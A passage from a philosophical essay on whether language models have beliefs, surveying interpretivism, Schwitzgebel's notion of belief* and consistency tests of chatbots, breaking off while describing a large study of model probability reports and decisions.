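The constraints on interpretation matter a lot because the same behaviour can fit very different combinations of belief and desire. Suppose Ann takes her umbrella whenever the probability she gives to rain, multiplied by how much she dislikes getting wet, is greater than how much she dislikes carrying the umbrella. Her dislike of carrying it is 1, and today she takes it. One interpreter concludes that she gives rain a probability of 0.9 and mildly dislikes getting wet, at 2. Another concludes that she gives rain a probability of only 0.3 but hates getting wet, at 5. The products are 1.8 and 1.5, both greater than 1, so both interpretations make sense of what she did.

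We can tell them apart by observing further choices. She might have only a bulky umbrella, with a disutility of 1.6 for carrying it. Or she might have to walk past a lawn sprinkler that is certain to soak her, with an umbrella so awkward that carrying it has a disutility of 3.

| Ann's choice | Chance of rain 0.9, cost of getting wet 2 | Chance of rain 0.3, cost of getting wet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible rain, umbrella costs 1** | 1.8 is more than 1, so she takes it | 1.5 is more than 1, so she takes it |
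| **Possible rain, umbrella costs 1.6** | 1.8 is more than 1.6, so she takes it | 1.5 is less than 1.6, so she leaves it |
| **Certain soaking, umbrella costs 3** | 2 is less than 3, so she leaves it | 5 is more than 3, so she takes it |

The bulky umbrella is only a limited test. If she takes it, the second interpreter can raise her probability of rain to 0.36, which multiplied by 5 also gives 1.8. The two interpretations then agree about every umbrella, however heavy, because her choices about rain reveal only the product of how likely she thinks rain is and how much she dislikes getting wet. The sprinkler is a better test because she is certain to get wet, so her choice depends only on how much she dislikes it.

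The second interpreter can keep his interpretation even in the sprinkler case. If Ann leaves the awkward umbrella behind, he can say that she thinks there is only a 0.4 chance that the sprinkler is on, because 0.4 times 5 is 2. He can respond to each new choice by adjusting another belief. Charity rules this out, because Ann can see the sprinkler running and ought to believe that it is on. If she has also just read a forecast that gives rain a 90% chance, and has no reason to distrust it, an interpreter should start with a figure close to 0.9 for her belief that it will rain.

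Some of the remaining freedom in interpretation is harmless. Doubling both how much Ann minds getting wet and how much she minds carrying the umbrella changes none of her choices, and here Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius is right. But a 0.9 chance of rain and a 0.3 chance are different beliefs, since only someone who holds the first should be surprised by a dry afternoon.

A chatbot that tells a user to see a doctor about a mole presents the same problem. It may give cancer a high probability, or its training may have made it weigh a missed cancer so heavily that it would give the same advice if it put the chance at one in a thousand. A tester can change the description of the mole, or say that the user is a dermatologist who wants a frank estimate, and see how the answer changes.

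Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a further ambiguity between believing something and merely accepting it. They take their sense of acceptance from the philosopher Michael Bratman: to accept a proposition is to treat it as good enough to act on. A barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with the stakes. A chatbot that answers as if a proposition were true in one kind of conversation might be doing either, so an interpreter has to vary the evidence and the stakes separately to tell which.

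### Whether being interpretable is enough

Interpretivists disagree about whether having a belief requires anything more than being interpretable as having it. *AI Wellbeing* takes two distinctions from the philosopher William Child. The first is between pure interpretivism, the view that being interpretable as having a belief is sufficient for having it, and supplemented interpretivism, the view that some further condition must also be met. The second is between the claim that believing consists in being interpretable as believing and the weaker claim that the two always occur together.

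One reason to add a condition is that we can easily interpret a thermometer as believing that the room is warm. Dennett requires belief talk to work better than plainer descriptions, which excludes both thermometers and thermostats.

The requirement does not exclude Block's lookup table. The table's replies make good sense as Aunt Bertha's opinions, and there are far too many of them for anyone to predict a reply by searching the table. An interpretivist who wants to deny that the table has beliefs has to add a condition about how a system produces its behaviour, which is a step towards functionalism.

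Adam Pautz keeps Lewis's idea that the facts about belief are whatever the best interpretation of someone makes them, but he gives consciousness a role that it does not have in the pure version. An interpreter applying charity ascribes beliefs that are reasonable on Ann's evidence, so something must settle what Ann's evidence is, and Pautz argues that Lewis did not supply it. Roughly, on Pautz's view, her conscious experience settles it. She has reason to believe that the sprinkler is on because she has the experience of seeing water. If chatbots have no experiences, an interpreter who follows Pautz cannot apply charity to them in this way, however sensible their answers are.

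### What ascribers contribute

Davidson uses the interpreter only to state the theory, so Kurt can have beliefs even if nobody interprets him. Other interpretivists give our actual practice of ascribing beliefs a larger role.

In Bruno Mölder's version, set out in his book *Mind Ascribed*, whether someone has a belief depends on whether it can properly be ascribed to them by the standards of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by what they think and want. On this view, there is no deeper mental property that an ascription has to match. Posłajko reports that Mölder separates two questions about realism, one about the metaphysical status of beliefs and the other about the status of our talk about them. Someone can deny that beliefs are entities in their own right without denying that statements about them are true or false.

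In *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, Curry (2018) holds that to believe something is to live in a certain pattern, meaning to be disposed to act, react, think and feel in ways that an actual ascriber identifies with taking the world to be some way. His cat Anouk believes it is dinner time if she lives in a pattern that somebody identifies with taking it to be dinner time. He compares this to the view that colours are relations between surfaces and those who see them. A tomato's surface reflects light in a certain way whether or not anyone is looking, but it takes a perceiver with the right kind of eyes to make that way of reflecting light count as red.

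Curry accepts that beliefs are relative to ascribers, so two people who sort a chatbot's behaviour differently could both be right about whether it believes something. Our habits of speech could also affect the facts, because a pattern that nobody yet identifies with taking the world to be some way could become a belief once people started to identify it that way. A chatbot would still have to live in the pattern, and if it feels nothing, it has at most part of what Curry describes. More recently, as Posłajko reports, Curry and Zawidzki have proposed that beliefs are natural kinds that are also socially constructed.

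One objection Curry lists is that ascribing a belief seems to be a kind of believing. If Anouk's belief depends on mine about her, mine apparently depends on someone else's about me. Davidson's version avoids this chain because it requires only that an interpreter could arrive at the ascription. It still explains belief in terms of interpreting, which only a thinker can do, so neither version would satisfy someone who hoped to define belief without mental words.

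### Interpreting a language model

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give the fullest application of interpretivism to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They define interpretivism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation, on their account, is accurate, covers a wide range of circumstances and makes its predictions easy to derive. The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to apply but predicts nothing, because we have no independent way of knowing when the apple will want to fall. By contrast, if a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy some, that she won't want more after three cups, and that she may well want it again tomorrow.

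Their example for language models is a prompt that introduces Lu as a professor of French history and asks for a list of facts about Lu. The model answers that Lu does research, teaches, holds office hours and reads French. Nobody could predict this list by working through the model's weights. The hypothesis that the model believes Lu is a French history professor, and has ordinary beliefs about such professors, predicts most of it immediately. The hypothesis may help even when the model makes something up. If the model states without any evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to put Lu's office in Cambridge.

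In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the redescription fallacy, which is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. On their view, someone commits this fallacy by replying that the better explanation of a model's behaviour is that it only predicts the next token. Interpretivists can add that we can't work out which token a model will predict just from knowing that it predicts the next one.

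The weak point is consistency. Lederman and Mahowald say that if a model constantly contradicted itself about Lu, the hypothesis would explain nothing, and that a model which did so on every subject would have no beliefs. An interpreter may excuse a few inconsistencies caused by a change of wording, as we excuse slips of the tongue, but widespread ones would count against the whole interpretation.

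An interpreter has to find desires as well as beliefs. Working out what a model believes therefore involves working out what it wants, the title question of Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Friedman and Duede quote Goldstein and Levinstein's remark that behavioural evidence "is much more limited for LLMs than it is for humans". There are plenty of transcripts, but little behaviour that reveals a steady aim rather than one the user has just supplied.

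Agents with aims of their own are easier to interpret. *AI Wellbeing* describes Smallville, a simulated town in which language models control the inhabitants. One inhabitant's initial description included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. The inhabitant then met every other resident, invited them and asked what they would like to do there. The goal connects these conversations, which would otherwise seem unrelated. Because the goal is written in the initial description, researchers could also check whether an observer who saw only the behaviour would infer it.

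### Names that nobody had used

Lederman and Mahowald also offer an argument from reference. Their opponent holds that a language model, like a photocopier or a library, passes on what people have written and has no beliefs. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because its author did. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even a model's new sentences could inherit their meaning in this way, because the words come from human text and the model reliably preserves whatever makes that text intelligible.

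Newly invented names are harder to explain. In one task, GPT-4 had to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for them and state some facts about them. It produced "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the model did the task properly, nobody in its training text had used the name for him. In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which nobody can have referred to before because the picture did not exist.

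On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something. If language models have intentions, they can introduce new names themselves. If they don't, the reference of those names must come from a human, and Lederman and Mahowald argue against each candidate. It can't come from the human raters used in later training, because models without that training would do much the same, or from whoever wrote the prompt, because a random process might have produced the same prompt. Readers are the most promising source, but being able to learn something from a text doesn't show that its words refer. A person could learn about tomorrow's weather from a frog that croaks something like "rain" on the right nights, even though the frog hasn't said anything.

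*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's outputs can get their meaning from its developers' intentions in designing it. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and that it would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful text. This objection does not seem decisive, because the same row of coloured flags can be a signal on a ship and a decoration in a shop.

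Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) reverse the argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They agree that literal meaning requires certain intentions, but deny that language models can plausibly have them, and conclude that the outputs mean nothing. Lederman and Mahowald's argument is therefore no stronger than the impression that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. They claim only that it provides some evidence, and they have some sympathy with a critic who rejects the impression. For an interpretivist, the example of Lu matters more because it bears directly on whether beliefs explain what the model does.

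### Whether interpretivism ascribes too much

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretivism ascribes mental states far too freely. We can explain the behaviour of a robot vacuum cleaner by saying that it wants to find the dust in a flat, and the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue by saying that it knows chess, but DeVita thinks such explanations can fit the behaviour without matching anything real. DeVita adds that words like "believe" belong to the psychology of living things, and that when researchers apply them to a language model, people will suppose that it has the same kinds of states as a person.

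DeVita prefers to describe these systems with "cognitive graphs". In the graph that corresponds to belief, the system responds to a query by drawing on the relevant part of its stored information and producing an output with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1.

Interpretivists can treat the vacuum cleaner like the thermostat, since a plain description of its routine predicts its behaviour at least as well as ascribing a desire does. They can't say this about a language model, because no comparably short description of it is available. DeVita would reply that the model may still lack the states we ascribe to it. But this reply assumes that having a belief takes more than being correctly interpretable as having it, which interpretivists deny. It needs an independent argument for that assumption, such as Block's table or the case for requiring consciousness.

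The warning about misunderstanding is stronger. Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion is modest, since they point out that on many theories spiders and fish have beliefs too, and they are sceptical that language models are conscious. A reader who sees only "language models have beliefs" will probably take it to mean more. Cognitive graphs avoid this risk but give up most of the predictions that ascribing a belief allows. The graph for belief connects a question with an answer and doesn't predict what else the system will do. If we instead ascribe to the system the belief that Lu teaches at Harvard, we also expect it to say that Lu's office is in Cambridge.

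### Which half of the charge applies

Much of the case against behaviourism also applies to pure interpretivism. If two people with the same history and surroundings would behave alike in every situation, Davidson's interpreter has to ascribe the same beliefs to both, whatever is going on inside them. Unlike Carnap and Hempel, the interpreter does not use a separate rule for each belief, so she avoids the problem that beliefs cannot be defined by behaviour without mentioning desires, or desires without mentioning beliefs.

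The interpreter also looks at more than behaviour. Ann might have a double who has spent her life on a film set, where hidden pipes supply all the "rain". The two women make the same movements and utter the same sentences, but the interpreter should take the double's beliefs to be about water from pipes. On Davidson's view, then, belief is a matter of both behaviour and its setting. Pautz's version moves further from behaviourism by requiring consciousness, as does any version that sets a condition on inner workings. Child's weaker claim, that believing and being interpretable merely go together, isn't behaviourist, because it allows the belief to be a state of the brain.

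Treating correct interpretation as a real fact removes the instrumentalist half, as long as an interpretation's correctness doesn't depend on what anyone finds useful. Davidson's and Lewis's accounts meet this condition. On both, as on the analytical behaviourist's, the hermit has beliefs, and an interpretation can be wrong even if everybody finds it useful.

Lederman and Mahowald only partly avoid making belief depend on the interpreter. They hold that people can be mistaken about what explains well. If ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, fooled someone for an hour, that person would still be wrong to credit it with beliefs, because a description of its stored responses would predict its blunders better. But one of their three standards is that predictions should be easy to derive, and ease depends on who derives them. Suppose researchers found a way of predicting a language model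 from its circuits that was as quick as ascribing beliefs and more accurate. By this standard the model might then have no beliefs, although nothing in it had changed. Lederman and Mahowald don't expect this, since neuroscience has not displaced talk of human beliefs. They could also reply that a suitcase is portable only relative to people of a certain strength, yet it is still a fact that it is portable. That defence is fair, but it makes belief a fact about usefulness, which is closer to instrumentalism than Davidson or Lewis came.

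The remaining difficulty is that two interpretations may tie for best. Lewis thought that a proof that two quite different interpretations satisfied all his constraints perfectly would show that he had missed a constraint. If he was wrong, there is no fact about which of the two sets of beliefs a person has, and we can only choose the more convenient one, as Dennett said of Ella. Such ties are probably more common with language models than with people. We know roughly what Ann wants because we know what people generally want, but we have no similar background knowledge for judging how much a chatbot minds being wrong about a mole.

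## Belief and belief*: Schwitzgebel's distinction

Behaviourists and pure interpretivists both hold that a believer's inner workings matter only for the behaviour they produce. Schwitzgebel calls such views superficialist. His own view is superficialist too, but he counts conscious experience among the facts that determine what someone believes. His answer to the charge depends on that difference.

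### What counts as the surface

Superficialism about a property is the view that having the property consists entirely in some set of readily observed facts. Someone who thinks that beauty is skin-deep is a superficialist about beauty. Superficialists can disagree about which facts count as superficial. One superficialist about cats might count a robot as a cat if it looks and acts enough like one, while another might also require the right internal organs but not the right DNA. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) imagines an exact copy of a cat that forms by chance from scattered matter. A superficialist can call it a cat, but someone who thinks that cats must have a certain evolutionary history cannot.

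Superficialists about belief also disagree about what counts as the surface. Behaviourists include only outward behaviour. Those Schwitzgebel calls intellectualists give most weight to what a person would sincerely endorse. His own "liberal" version gives equal weight to what people do, experience and infer.

Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone with this belief is disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted on seeing them, and to think less of a friend's taste if the friend turns up in a pair. The first two dispositions are behavioural, the third is phenomenal, and the fourth is cognitive, because it is a disposition to enter a further mental state. On his view, a person who has this whole pattern robustly, across a wide variety of situations, thereby has the belief, whatever kind of brain they have and even if they have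 none.

Nobody could write out the full pattern, and each part of it holds only if other things are equal. A tactful person won't say what they think to a friend who is proud of a new pair of plaid dungarees. Someone who wants to put off a suitor might even wear a pair, and Schwitzgebel counts the disposition to do so in those rare circumstances as part of the belief.

We therefore need some way to tell an excused exception from a sign that the belief is missing. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Joe denies that there is beer in his fridge. If he is stingy and wants to keep it for himself, we expect him to go to the fridge once his guest has left, so the denial does not count against the belief. If he is not lying and has not misunderstood the question, we expect him to act in other ways as if there were no beer there, for example by driving to the shop for some. Schwitzgebel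 doubts that any explicit rule could replace our judgement about such cases. He can also account for Putnam's super-spartans, because they still feel pain and have an obvious reason for not showing it.

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert enjoys parties, talks a lot and takes the lead in groups. Something in the extravert's brain presumably produces these tendencies, but being an extravert consists in having them. A creature with the same tendencies and a very different brain would be just as extraverted.

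### Cognitive terms as placeholders

The cognitive dispositions seem to bring back states that nobody can observe directly. When Ann sees a friend in plaid dungarees and concludes that he has poor taste, for example, she acquires another belief. Schwitzgebel answers that this belief also consists of dispositions. Ann will tend to ignore the friend's advice about curtains, to feel uneasy when he offers to choose her a hat, and to draw further conclusions, such as that he shouldn't decorate the office. Each of those conclusions again consists of dispositions to act, feel and infer.

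If we spelled out the dispositions one belief at a time, some cognitive terms would always remain, and we would sometimes return to a belief we had already mentioned. Schwitzgebel therefore suggests eliminating all the cognitive terms together, by the method Lewis used to define belief and desire at once. The cognitive terms would then be placeholders in a network that we could describe entirely in terms of behaviour and experience. He claims only that this is possible in principle and does not attempt it.

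Lewis wanted definitions without any mental words. Schwitzgebel's network still contains words for experiences, such as "revulsion" and "surprise", so eliminating the cognitive terms would not turn his account into behaviourism. He was less ambitious about elimination in his earlier paper, where he said that he had no "behaviorist agenda" and was happy to mention some beliefs in describing others, since this is circular only for someone who hopes to replace all talk of belief. Elimination matters more for belief*, because its network has to rest on behaviour alone.

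### Why not look deeper?

Schwitzgebel defends superficialism on intuitive, practical and scientific grounds. The intuitive argument uses creatures whose insides and dispositions don't match in the way ours do. Suppose an alien sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet. It recoils and exclaims something in its own language, using its regular noun for such garments and its regular adjective for things it finds ugly. It would never buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who would. It has the same feelings and draws the same conclusions as a human who hates plaid dungarees, but its internal workings are as different from ours as all this allows. Schwitzgebel thinks most of us would naturally say the alien believes that plaid dungarees are hideous.

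In the opposite case, from his 2012 paper, a brain scanner finds a sentence stored in Andi's head that means "giraffes are born six feet tall". But Andi would guess that newborn giraffes are no more than three feet tall, and she is surprised when a zookeeper tells her the truth. She has no odd beliefs about numbers or anything else that would explain this. It would be strange to insist that she believed it all along. Many representationalists can agree, because they require the believer to use the stored sentence in the right way and Andi doesn't use it at all. Schwitzgebel responds by looking for the largest mismatch between inner structure and dispositions that their theory allows, and asking which of the two we would rather use to decide what someone believes.

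It is less clear what to say when behaviour and experience don't match. People's intuitions probably differ about a being that acts exactly like a believer but has no experiences. If it avoids dungarees but feels secret delight when it sees them, or merely hears a trumpet in its head, we become much more reluctant to say that it finds them hideous. If a person has the experience but is paralysed, the paralysis excuses the lack of behaviour. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", who have thoughts and wishes about the weather but are built so that they can never act on them, and Schwitzgebel is willing to ascribe beliefs to them. But we hardly know what to say about someone who feels passionately sure of something yet, with no excuse, has no inclination to say it or act on it. These reactions fit an account that includes both behaviour and experience. However, the argument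 is only as strong as readers' agreement with them, and Schwitzgebel expects disagreement about the being without experience, which is the case closest to a robot.

Posłajko thinks ordinary people understand a belief as a stored inner state that causes what we do. One piece of evidence is that we say people act as they do "because" of what they believe. Schwitzgebel replies that "because" doesn't have to introduce a hidden cause. We say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and even that a curve gets steeper because its equation is exponential. He accepts that people sometimes talk about beliefs as stored causes. In his view, the everyday notion has conflicting strands, and we can make it precise in more than one way.

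Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues that when ordinary usage doesn't settle how to define a term, we may choose according to what we care about. Any sensible definition of "person" includes you and excludes a coffee mug, but the facts may not settle whether a conscious robot would be a person, and our decision will then partly express our values. He applies this to Daniel, a graduate student who says with complete conviction that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as professors. Yet Daniel is unintentionally condescending to people clearing tables in a diner, and he spontaneously defers to doctors and engineers. An intellectualist would say that Daniel believes in equal respect. Schwitzgebel classes him as an in-between case, partly because calling him a believer would direct attention away from how he treats people.

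Schwitzgebel invents some words to help choose between deep and superficial accounts of belief. Suppose your friend Trina *believes* that plaid dungarees are hideous. Your friend Jordan has all the same dispositions but a different inner architecture, so a strict defender of a deep account has to say that Jordan only *schmelieves* it. If you were buying birthday presents for both of them, you would want a word for what they have in common, say *lululieve*. It would also be the right word for anyone you had just met, since you wouldn't know how they worked inside, and for most purposes it would be more useful than the other two. Schwitzgebel concludes that people would soon use it almost all the time, and that it is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" in the first place.

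Schwitzgebel's scientific argument is a reply to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view that psychologists should study stored representations. He does not object to studying underlying structures. But he says this produces a science of human beings, or of mammals, and we should not use it to decide in advance whether an alien or an AI system can believe anything. Psychologists who study extraversion are also doing science, even if they never find out what produces it in the brain.

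He adds that deep accounts create puzzles of their own, and describes three in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (Schwitzgebel 2023). The first is which representation causes an action on a given occasion. When a nurse goes to fetch some pills, the cause might be a representation that the pills are in the drawer, in the second drawer on the left, or in the usual place, and it seems odd to suppose that exactly one of these must be right. The second is how much we store. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and perhaps fewer than 127, and it is hard to say which of these beliefs we store and which we work out as needed. The third is how to represent gradual changes of belief and in-between cases like Daniel's.

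The puzzle about planets is less serious for someone who thinks we store something like a map, since a single map can contain all these facts. In his 2012 paper, Schwitzgebel objects that maps contain too much. A map represents everything that follows from it, including things its owner would need some mathematics to notice and presumably does not yet believe.

### Believers without experience

A behaviourist could accept nearly all of these arguments against deep accounts, since none of them shows that experience has to be part of the surface. Schwitzgebel's main reason for including experience is again practical. If a friend warmly praised our new boyfriend's dungarees while thinking how awful they were, a description of her outward behaviour would leave out something we care about.

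If experience is part of the pattern, a being without experience lacks a large part of what makes up belief. Schwitzgebel thinks such a being could be at best an in-between believer, however well it behaves. His account allows for in-between cases because a believer only has to match the pattern well enough, and there is no sharp line between matching and not matching.

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* uses human cases to illustrate in-between belief. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it at lunch with a friend, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is suspicious and doesn't believe his excuses. In some moods she would admit it to her therapist, and in others she would take the admission back. She is confident each time, though of different things, so she isn't just 60 percent sure. According to Schwitzgebel, once we have described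 all these tendencies, there is nothing more to learn about what she really believes. Likewise, if we knew that a robot had every behavioural disposition of a believer but no experiences, we would know everything relevant to whether it believed, and the most careful answer would be "partly".

Schwitzgebel does not insist strongly on experience. He says that his main aim is to defend superficialism in general, that we often care more about behaviour than about inner life, and that he has no strong objection to a practical defence of the behaviourist version. He adds that making consciousness central to belief may soon look old-fashioned.

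### The definition of belief*

On this account, whether an AI system has beliefs depends on whether it is conscious. Schwitzgebel says most scientists and members of the public think no AI system is yet meaningfully conscious. He expects this consensus to break down before long and no new one to form for a long time, because every test for consciousness relies on assumptions that somebody can reasonably reject. Meanwhile, people will need to tell each other what these systems are likely to do.

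Schwitzgebel proposes belief* for this purpose. A system has a belief* if and only if it has the right behavioural dispositions, and cognitive dispositions that we can define through networks of behavioural ones. Saying that a system has a belief* leaves open whether it is conscious. Ordinary people have beliefs* as well as beliefs.

We already make similar allowances for animals. In his 2012 paper, Schwitzgebel suggests that when we say a dog believes there is a bone by the tree, we tacitly agree to ignore the part of the pattern that involves speech. This misleads nobody, because everyone knows dogs can't talk. A tacit agreement would work less well for machines, because people disagree about whether they have experiences, so the asterisk makes the allowance explicit.

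Schwitzgebel gives five conditions under which a language model might have a given belief*. For the belief* that Paris is the capital of France, they are roughly as follows.

1. When someone asks directly, the model consistently answers that Paris is the capital, in those words or similar ones.
2. It frequently mentions this when it is relevant to something else, for instance when a user asks why so many embassies are in Paris.
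3. It rarely denies it, rarely claims not to know it, and rarely denies anything that plainly follows from it together with the model's other beliefs*, such as that the French capital is on the Seine.
4. It commonly draws conclusions from it and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is writing. If a user says that a meeting is in the French capital, the model says that the meeting is in Paris, or enters a state that makes it readier to say so later.
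5. These tendencies are fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence that Paris is not the capital.

The condition about conclusions refers to a state, which is the cognitive part of the definition. We identify this state by the output it leads to, so we don't need to know what it is like inside the network. We can't test a belief* entirely by itself, because some of the conditions mention the model's other beliefs*. If a model believed* that Paris was on the Loire, it would fail to say that the capital is on the Seine, but this wouldn't mean that it didn't believe* that Paris is the capital.

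An earlier version appeared in Schwitzgebel's blog post *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023). It had no separate stability condition, and it required a model not to deny things that *imply* the proposition. That requirement was too strict. "It is raining hard" implies "it is raining", but a model can deny the first and still believe* the second. The 2026 version corrects this by referring instead to what follows *from* the proposition.

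Schwitzgebel regards the vagueness of words such as "consistently" and "rarely" as an advantage. We are just as vague about how often somebody has to enjoy a party to be an extravert.

### Paris, waffles and manganese

Schwitzgebel tested the models available to him against these conditions. In 2023, GPT-4 rejected his suggestion that Nice was the capital of France. It also recommended places other than Paris for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. He concluded that it perhaps did believe* that Paris is the capital. By 2026 he was describing language models as showing excellent stability on such widely shared knowledge.

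He also asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Manganese is number 25, so the answer is cobalt, number 27. GPT-4 first gave iron, number 26, then switched without explanation to technetium, number 43. In March 2025 he put the question to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered correctly only some of the time. In one reply it began by naming iron. It then correctly calculated that the number should be 27, identified 27 as iron, listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and ended by naming cobalt. The model did not consistently give the right answer, and it contradicted that answer by naming iron. Schwitzgebel concluded that it probably had no belief* about which element was in that position.

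ChatGPT 4.5 was no more consistent about whether waffles are better than eggs. It sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes declined to choose until he pressed it. This seems less serious, because a person who had never formed a view on the question might answer just as erratically, and we would conclude only that they had no opinion. In the manganese reply, by contrast, the model produced all the facts it needed and still gave two answers.

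Schwitzgebel concluded that language models generally did not meet the conditions, though they did for some common knowledge. His conclusion applies to models from March 2025 and earlier, and researchers have since tested newer ones for consistency on a much larger scale.

Schwitzgebel expects no exact boundary between a model's beliefs* and what he calls its "wobbly responding". Human beings are inconsistent too, so we shouldn't demand perfect consistency from models. He recommends saying that a model has a belief* whenever this is good enough for the purpose at hand. In his earlier paper he treats human belief in much the same way. A child revising for a test remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether they were refugees or warriors. We can say that she believes the Pilgrims landed then if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, but not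 if we want to know whether she realises that Europeans had arrived. The same applies to a model that names cobalt nineteen times out of twenty. Someone filling in a crossword can treat this as a belief*, but a chemist who plans to let the model order supplies unsupervised should not.

### The robot and the missing pills

Belief* is easier to ascribe to a robot, because a robot can act as well as produce text. If somebody moves the pills from the drawer to a cupboard while the nursing robot is out of the room, the robot rolls to the drawer because it believes* that the pills are still there.

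A second robot with identical software that had been in the room when the pills were moved would go to the cupboard. To predict where each robot would go, the staff would need to know what it had seen, as well as how robots of this type work. "This one thinks the pills are in the drawer" is a short way to pass that on. In 2023, Schwitzgebel expected talk of beliefs* to become more useful once language models had bodies, because one robot might have scanned a room that another had never entered.

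A robot that rolls to the drawer could still be heading for its charging point, but a sufficiently sophisticated robot with the belief* that the pills are in the drawer will do much more. Before it leaves, it will tell a colleague that the pills are there. When it finds the drawer empty, it will say something like "The pills are supposed to be here; did somebody move them?" and start a search or call for help, or at least not hold out an empty hand to the client. A robot that was only going to recharge would do none of this. Once the robot has seen the empty drawer, it should also stop saying that the pills are there. This doesn't count against its earlier belief*, because the stability condition makes an exception for new evidence.

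A human nurse might do and say the same things. The nurse would probably also feel surprised at the empty drawer, but perhaps nobody knows whether the robot feels anything. We can say that the robot believed* the pills were there without settling whether it does. Schwitzgebel expects us to speak similarly of delivery robots that know* a pavement is closed and companion robots that remember* a friend's birthday.

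### How the asterisk disappears

Schwitzgebel predicts that people will drop the asterisk and say that the robot "believes" the pills are in the drawer, even if they are convinced that robots have no experiences. He expects this to begin as a loose extension of the word. After enough use it will seem literal, and asking whether the robot *really* believes it will sound like "a philosopher's quibble". The word "computer" changed in a similar way. It used to mean a person who did calculations, but now it applies literally to a laptop.

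Schwitzgebel expects people to keep caring about consciousness and arguing about whether robots have it, but he thinks they will need a word other than "belief" to mark the difference. He also thinks that anti-realists such as Posłajko should welcome the change. If there is no deep fact about what belief is, apart from how we use the word, we can use it in whatever way is convenient.

Some evidence suggests that the change has not gone very far. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, recounts a talk about how language models make medical decisions. As soon as the speaker mentioned the models' "reported beliefs", someone in the audience objected to the word because language models may not have beliefs as people do. The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either. News From The States reports on a study that searched news writing for mental verbs,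 such as "needs", "learns" and "understands", applied to AI or ChatGPT. Mackiewicz, one of the researchers, said that these pairings were less frequent than earlier research and opinion pieces would suggest.

Neither report is much evidence for or against the forecast. Academics at a seminar are unusually likely to object to a word, and journalists probably write more carefully than people talk. Schwitzgebel is also predicting how we will speak when robots that fetch pills and deliver parcels are a normal part of life. But the seminar shows that speakers can't yet drop the asterisk without somebody noticing.

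### The answer to the charge

Schwitzgebel answers the charge right after this forecast: "No, not about belief", only about belief*. He says the robots he describes would be "at best in-between cases of believers" in our current language, although they would be perfect examples of believers*.

Spelled out step by step, the answer goes like this.

1. In our present language, to believe something is to match well enough a pattern of behavioural, phenomenal and cognitive dispositions.
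2. A being with no conscious experience lacks all the phenomenal dispositions, so it is at best an in-between believer, however it behaves.
3. Believing therefore involves more than behaving like a believer, and an ascription of belief can be wrong even if it predicts behaviour perfectly. Behaviourist instrumentalism is false of belief.
4. To believe* something is to have the behavioural dispositions of a believer, together with cognitive dispositions definable from behavioural ones.
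5. An ascription of belief* only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand.
6. Behaviourist instrumentalism is therefore true of belief*.
7. Some AI systems have beliefs* or soon will, and we can say so without deciding whether they are conscious.
8. Speakers will probably drop the asterisk, and "belief" will then come to mean what "belief*" means now.
9. This would be a change in the meaning of a word. People who later say that robots "believe" things will be ascribing what we now call belief*, and they will not have shown that what we now call belief was only ever a matter of useful talk about behaviour.

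## How well ascribed beliefs predict what language models do

Schwitzgebel tried out his conditions for belief* on a few questions about capitals, waffles and the periodic table. Smolin and Wilder tested a related idea on more than 200,000 answers. If a model behaves as though it believes something to a certain degree, a single number for that degree should help predict its answers to many different questions about the matter, whereas no single number will help if the answers are largely unrelated.

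They used three kinds of case. In the first, a model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, including details such as age, weight and smoking, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. The model takes the position of an innocent player and judges whether a particular opponent is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about two versions of a survey experiment and forecasts which produced the higher average answer. In one experiment, people read a news story about either rising share prices or mobile phone networks, then said how blue-collar workers had fared over the past year.

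There were 500 cases of each kind, and for every case the researchers asked each model for 16 outputs, using a separate prompt for each. Three of the outputs are reports of how likely something is: a numerical probability, a choice from five phrases running from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice from five numerical ranges. The other thirteen are decisions. One is a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve use three framings, with four versions of each:

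- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one.
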